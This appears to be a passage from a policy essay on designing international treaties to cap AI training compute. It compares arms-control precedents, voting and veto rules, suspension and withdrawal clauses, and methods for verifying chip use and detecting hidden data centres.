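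The missile treaties are a better guide for an agreement to limit how much computing power each side uses. The INF Treaty and New START worked between rivals, set separate obligations for each and covered objects that inspectors could count. The largest data centres share some of these features. Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households, and Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading system of 2030 would need 9,000 megawatts if recent trends continued. A site that size is hard to hide, but Pilz and colleagues also expect companies to spread training over several locations when power runs short, which would make counting harder. An agreement of this kind has to include China, because no American government would accept a limit that bound only the United States.

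The most relevant precedent for controls on models is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme. Biological weapons resemble dangerous models in that a small team can hide the work and a single holder can cause great harm. Including a state in an agreement on models would therefore achieve little unless others could check what its developers tested and released.

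The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent because it bans toxic chemicals only for certain purposes and lets industry use them for others. An agreement on AI models could similarly ban publishing models with a specified dangerous ability and leave other models unrestricted. The Convention's inspection system would be harder to apply to models. Inspectors found traces of undeclared chemicals in Syria years after the work had taken place, but a developer can delete a model, or keep a copy on a few disks, without leaving similar traces.

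Export controls on missile technology could slow a country even after it had obtained designs. Indian scientists said they already had the drawings for the rocket engines whose technology Russia withheld, but India still needed years of industrial work to make use of them. Somebody who has downloaded an AI model can use it the same day, so withholding know-how can slow an AI programme only before the model is published.

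The landmine treaty is a poor precedent for controls on chips and models. A country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer even if Russia keeps its stock. But a country that gives up advanced chips gains no such protection from a rival that keeps them, and one that stops publishing models is still exposed to models published elsewhere. Voting a state off a council, as the OPCW's members did to Russia, would not take away its chips or models.

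## How could an AI agreement include such a state without giving it a veto?

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement to limit AI training would need both of them, whatever their records. The other members don't have to let either one block every decision in exchange for joining. They can write separate rules for admitting a state, updating the limits, ordering an inspection and punishing a breach.

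Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer one of the most detailed proposals, a 15-article draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and fear that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Their draft would therefore ban the largest training runs everywhere. Governments that wanted a much milder limit would face the same choices about membership and voting.

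### Conditions of entry and membership in stages

The Nuclear Suppliers Group had little to bargain with once it had admitted China. Before giving an applicant a vote, members of an AI agreement could require it to register its chips, admit inspectors and pass a law that lets it stop a training run. This would delay membership, and nothing would limit the applicant in the meantime. A powerful applicant may also refuse to let weaker states examine it.

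The MIRI draft applies its main conditions after a state joins. Within 120 days, a party must declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep those chips at sites open to inspectors. In return, it can normally import more AI chips. Chipmaking equipment is harder to get, because the United States and China must both approve each transfer after judging whether the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that chips last only a few years, whereas a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. It makes sense to be most careful with benefits that members cannot take back, especially when the recipient has left agreements before.

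Membership in stages would spread the risk further. A state might first exchange information, later import chips and finally vote, with each step depending on how it had behaved in the last. An appendix to the draft sketches such a path for the United States and China:

1. They issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other in confidence where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs.
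3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They bring the full treaty into force.

Their November 2026 agreement to exchange testing methods and report serious incidents to each other resembles the early steps. The risk is that a state stops at the stage that suits it, having gained information and more time to hide chips without accepting any limit.

### Majority and weighted voting

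A two-thirds rule prevents one state from blocking a decision, as it did in the OPCW's vote on Syria. But a major power may refuse to join a body that can outvote it. One compromise is to give more voting power to states with more at stake. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally let two thirds of the parties voting tighten its limits if they accounted for at least half of all parties' consumption of those chemicals.

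Allocating votes in proportion to computing power would bring the veto back. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of computing power, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, so any rule that required support from states with half the computing power would give the United States a veto. Members could prevent this by capping each state's votes. With a cap of 15, for example, the United States and China would have 15 votes each and the others a combined 10.

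| Votes needed out of 40 | US and China agree | US and the others agree | China and the others agree | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half (21) | 30, passes | 25, passes | 25, passes | Nobody |
| Two thirds (27) | 30, passes | 25, fails | 25, fails | The US or China |

A higher threshold would give a veto to each of the two states that the cap was meant to restrain, although higher thresholds usually protect minorities. The United States might well reject the lower threshold, because it could lose a vote even though it would have three quarters of the computing power.

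Members also have to check the rest of the rules for vetoes. In the World Trade Organization, a dispute panel's findings take effect unless every member opposes them, so the losing side can't block them. But members appointed appeal judges by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the appeals body was left with too few judges to hear cases.

### Updating technical limits

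A limit on AI training goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, developers need only about a third as many arithmetic operations as the year before to reach the same level of ability. The MIRI draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. If efficiency kept improving at that rate and one member vetoed every update, a permitted run three years from now could produce a model that would take about 27 times the limit to train today. The draft also restricts research to try to slow these efficiency gains.

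It also lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better procedure for a body with a member that habitually blocks decisions. If its council recommends a technical change to the annexes, the change passes unless a party objects within 90 days. An objection sends the matter to the annual conference, which can decide by a two-thirds vote, so an objector can delay a change but not veto it.

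The drawback is that a state may have to obey a limit it voted against. Members could make this easier to accept by using the faster procedure only to adjust numbers within an agreed range and requiring a formal amendment for anything else.

### Suspension and return

Existing suspension clauses make members vote on whether a state has broken the rules, which gives its allies a chance to protect it. An AI agreement could instead list breaches that suspend a state automatically, such as refusing an inspection or running an undeclared computing cluster above a certain size. The state would lose its vote and its right to import chips, but keep its obligations. Members could still vote to lift the suspension, but the state's allies would have to win that vote.

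Automatic penalties could punish a clerical error as severely as a deception, and a careful state could cheat while staying just outside every definition of a violation. Giving members a few weeks to correct the register would protect honest ones, but it would not prevent this kind of cheating.

The treaty should also let a suspended state regain its rights in stages, which the OPCW's original terms for Syria did not allow. Chip imports could resume once the state opened the site and its records, and its vote could return once inspectors had accounted for the chips. A government might then decide that cheating is worth a temporary suspension, so a state should have to wait longer after a second breach. The MIRI draft has no clause on suspension or return, but its council can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware and call for sanctions.

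### The two-power council

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think the two countries together could persuade or press nearly every other state to join. A small council can also change the rules faster.

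The draft therefore gives vetoes only to the United States and China, the council's initial members. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, even if all the other parties object. The council can admit more members, but until it admitted Russia, Russia would have no more formal say than any other party outside the council. This prevents Russian obstruction, but it asks about 190 governments to accept rules that the United States and China can rewrite.

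Neither the United States nor China would have to trust the other's word or the technical body's. Each would run its own verification using its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This arrangement is sensible for two rivals but less attractive to a French company, whose declarations would go to both governments.

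States outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from its members. They could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest stopping that too if necessary. Taiwan could promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

The effect of a veto by either of the two powers would depend on what happens when there is no decision. Vetoing a training run would stop it and so strengthen the limits, but vetoing an inspection would protect the suspect. Either power could also use its veto to hold up the budget or the appointment of the technical body's head.

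If the United States or China broke the agreement, it could use its veto to stop the council from finding a violation. The other would then have to act alone. The draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. It says these actions should be a last resort, and other parties promise not to treat them as provocations. It is hard to imagine the United States keeping that promise after a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas. The council would review the strike afterwards, but China could veto any criticism.

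### The conditional treaty

A milder proposal would let AI development continue as long as the models passed tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty covering models above a threshold of computing power. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test these models during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to make sure the developer paused. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each used.

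The treaty would have to include the United States and China, but it would not need a council of the two. A government that could keep developing AI would also have less reason to leave than under the MIRI draft. The weakness is in the testing. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. China's institute would then clear Chinese models and the American institute would clear American ones, so each government would largely judge its own projects, although neither could block the other's. The proposal also has no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes.

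### What inspectors can check and what they may reveal

Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on whether anyone is using chips for large training runs, which inspectors have a better chance of detecting.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared chips are doing what their operator says and confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. It describes three kinds of technical check (security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use) and three that rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). Governments could start using the checks that rely on people with little preparation, though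 a state with enough loyal staff might defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress.

There has been some progress since. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into one AI chip and detected almost all the forbidden training, including attempts to disguise it. But the method compares the current with earlier recordings of permitted work, and if the operator has corrupted those recordings, it can miss training without any sign of a problem. It also has to work in a data centre with many thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still have to interpret this raw evidence.

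*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing cloud companies' logs and bills to calculate how much computing each customer has done. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran. A thousand H100s, each with a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days at half that speed. A customer could avoid notice by splitting the work among several companies, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises about identity checks.

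Hidden sites are the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding them is the first check to fail as violations require less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them.

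| Question | What can be checked now | What remains undeveloped |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the data centres? | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Reliable detection of smaller ones |
| Who owns the chips? | About 78 per cent, by company | Tracing the rest, including smuggled chips |
| How much computing has a customer used? | Logs and bills, if the cloud company cooperates | Following a customer across several companies |
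| What are declared chips doing? | Visits, interviews and reports from whistleblowers | Sensors and chip features that can withstand a determined government |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that adequate chip features would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would keep inspectors at the sites, which increases the risk that secrets leak. Their draft forbids inspectors to take away data and allows more automated checks at military or intelligence sites. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data confidentially on devices that both sides have examined. But limiting what inspectors may reveal leaves other members with less evidence when they vote on a suspension.

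### A hidden data centre

Suppose a member keeps 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse. The site uses about 1 megawatt, so satellites would probably miss it. The chips could complete a forbidden training run in about 12 days. An engineer gives purchase records and photographs to another government. The accused state says the chips are for weather forecasting. On a 15-member council, ten members favour an inspection, three, including the accused, oppose it, and two abstain.

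If inspections require consensus, an accused state can keep inspectors out of a warehouse by objecting. Other members can still publish the evidence against that state and stop selling it chips.

Under a two-thirds rule, the inspection goes ahead, because ten of 15 votes is just enough even if abstentions count toward the total. The accused state could still block it by persuading one of the ten to abstain. It could also refuse to let the inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so the state would be suspended without anyone having to prove what was inside. If it lets the inspectors in and they find the chips, it can begin to recover its rights by declaring the chips.

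Under the two-power council, the outcome depends on who is accused.

| Accused state | Consensus | Two thirds | Council of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Russia blocks the inspection | Inspection goes ahead | Goes ahead if both powers agree |
| China | China blocks it | Inspection goes ahead | China blocks it |
| United States | The United States blocks it | Inspection goes ahead | The United States blocks it |

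Even under the two-thirds rule, suspension would hurt these states very differently. Russia has few chips and would lose its legal supply. China would lose its supply of foreign chips but could use its own. The other members could withhold Dutch machines and Taiwanese manufacturing from the United States, but they would damage their own companies and lose access to American chip designs.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. In this example, it would take 12 votes to stop the inspection, but at most two of the members allowed to vote oppose it. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the convention's but reversed this rule, so that both powers have to approve each one. Restoring the convention's rule would do more than any other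 single change to stop either power from protecting itself. Governments might still not use the procedure, since none requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The speed of inspections matters too. Under the MIRI draft, the accused state has five days to explain itself and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council calls for an inspection. In those six days, the 1,000 chips could complete half of the forbidden run.

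### Withdrawal clauses

A state that expects to lose a vote may leave instead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the withdrawal terms of earlier treaties. START and the Biological Weapons Convention both adopted the NPT's "extraordinary events" test, with six months' notice for START and three for the convention. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice but no such reason. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice and bound its parties for about 14 years. None of the treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

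Finke thinks an AI agreement needs such conditions because its members would give up large economic benefits. The paper recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose when to relax the limits. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave early on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre. That would give members time to respond if an outsider began building one. If no outsider could build one, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

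The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The second condition matters more because, by the draft's figures, a state that kept 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in less than three hours once it had left. But a government determined to leave could keep its chips anyway. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures but leave them out of their draft. One is a set of switches that would let each power shut down the other's data centres, though few governments would give a rival that kind of control over a major industry.

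### Can any clause bind a power that is able to leave?

Sceptics can argue that all these clauses matter only to states too weak to ignore them. Russia, China and the United States have all withdrawn from agreements or defied rulings. Finke largely concedes the point. Unless members can physically stop one another's AI development, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Schmidt's study of treaty withdrawals suggests that concern for reputation is a weak restraint.

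Supporters of an agreement can reply that it doesn't have to make leaving impossible. A government joins because it wants its rivals to accept limits, and leaving would free them from those limits too. The Soviet Union could have left the INF Treaty at any time, but it would have faced American missiles in Europe again. Members of an agreement also learn where one another's chips are, and they would still know this after a withdrawal. Without an agreement, they might have to rely on threats alone. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They rate its risk of war as high, and doubt that it would be stable unless each side could see what the others were doing.

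Whether an unreliable state would stay in the agreement depends on how much it could gain by leaving first. If a few months' lead were worth little, the prospect of its rivals also abandoning the limits could keep it in. But if it believed that one training run would give it a lasting advantage over everyone else, neither that prospect nor the damage to its reputation would be likely to stop it.
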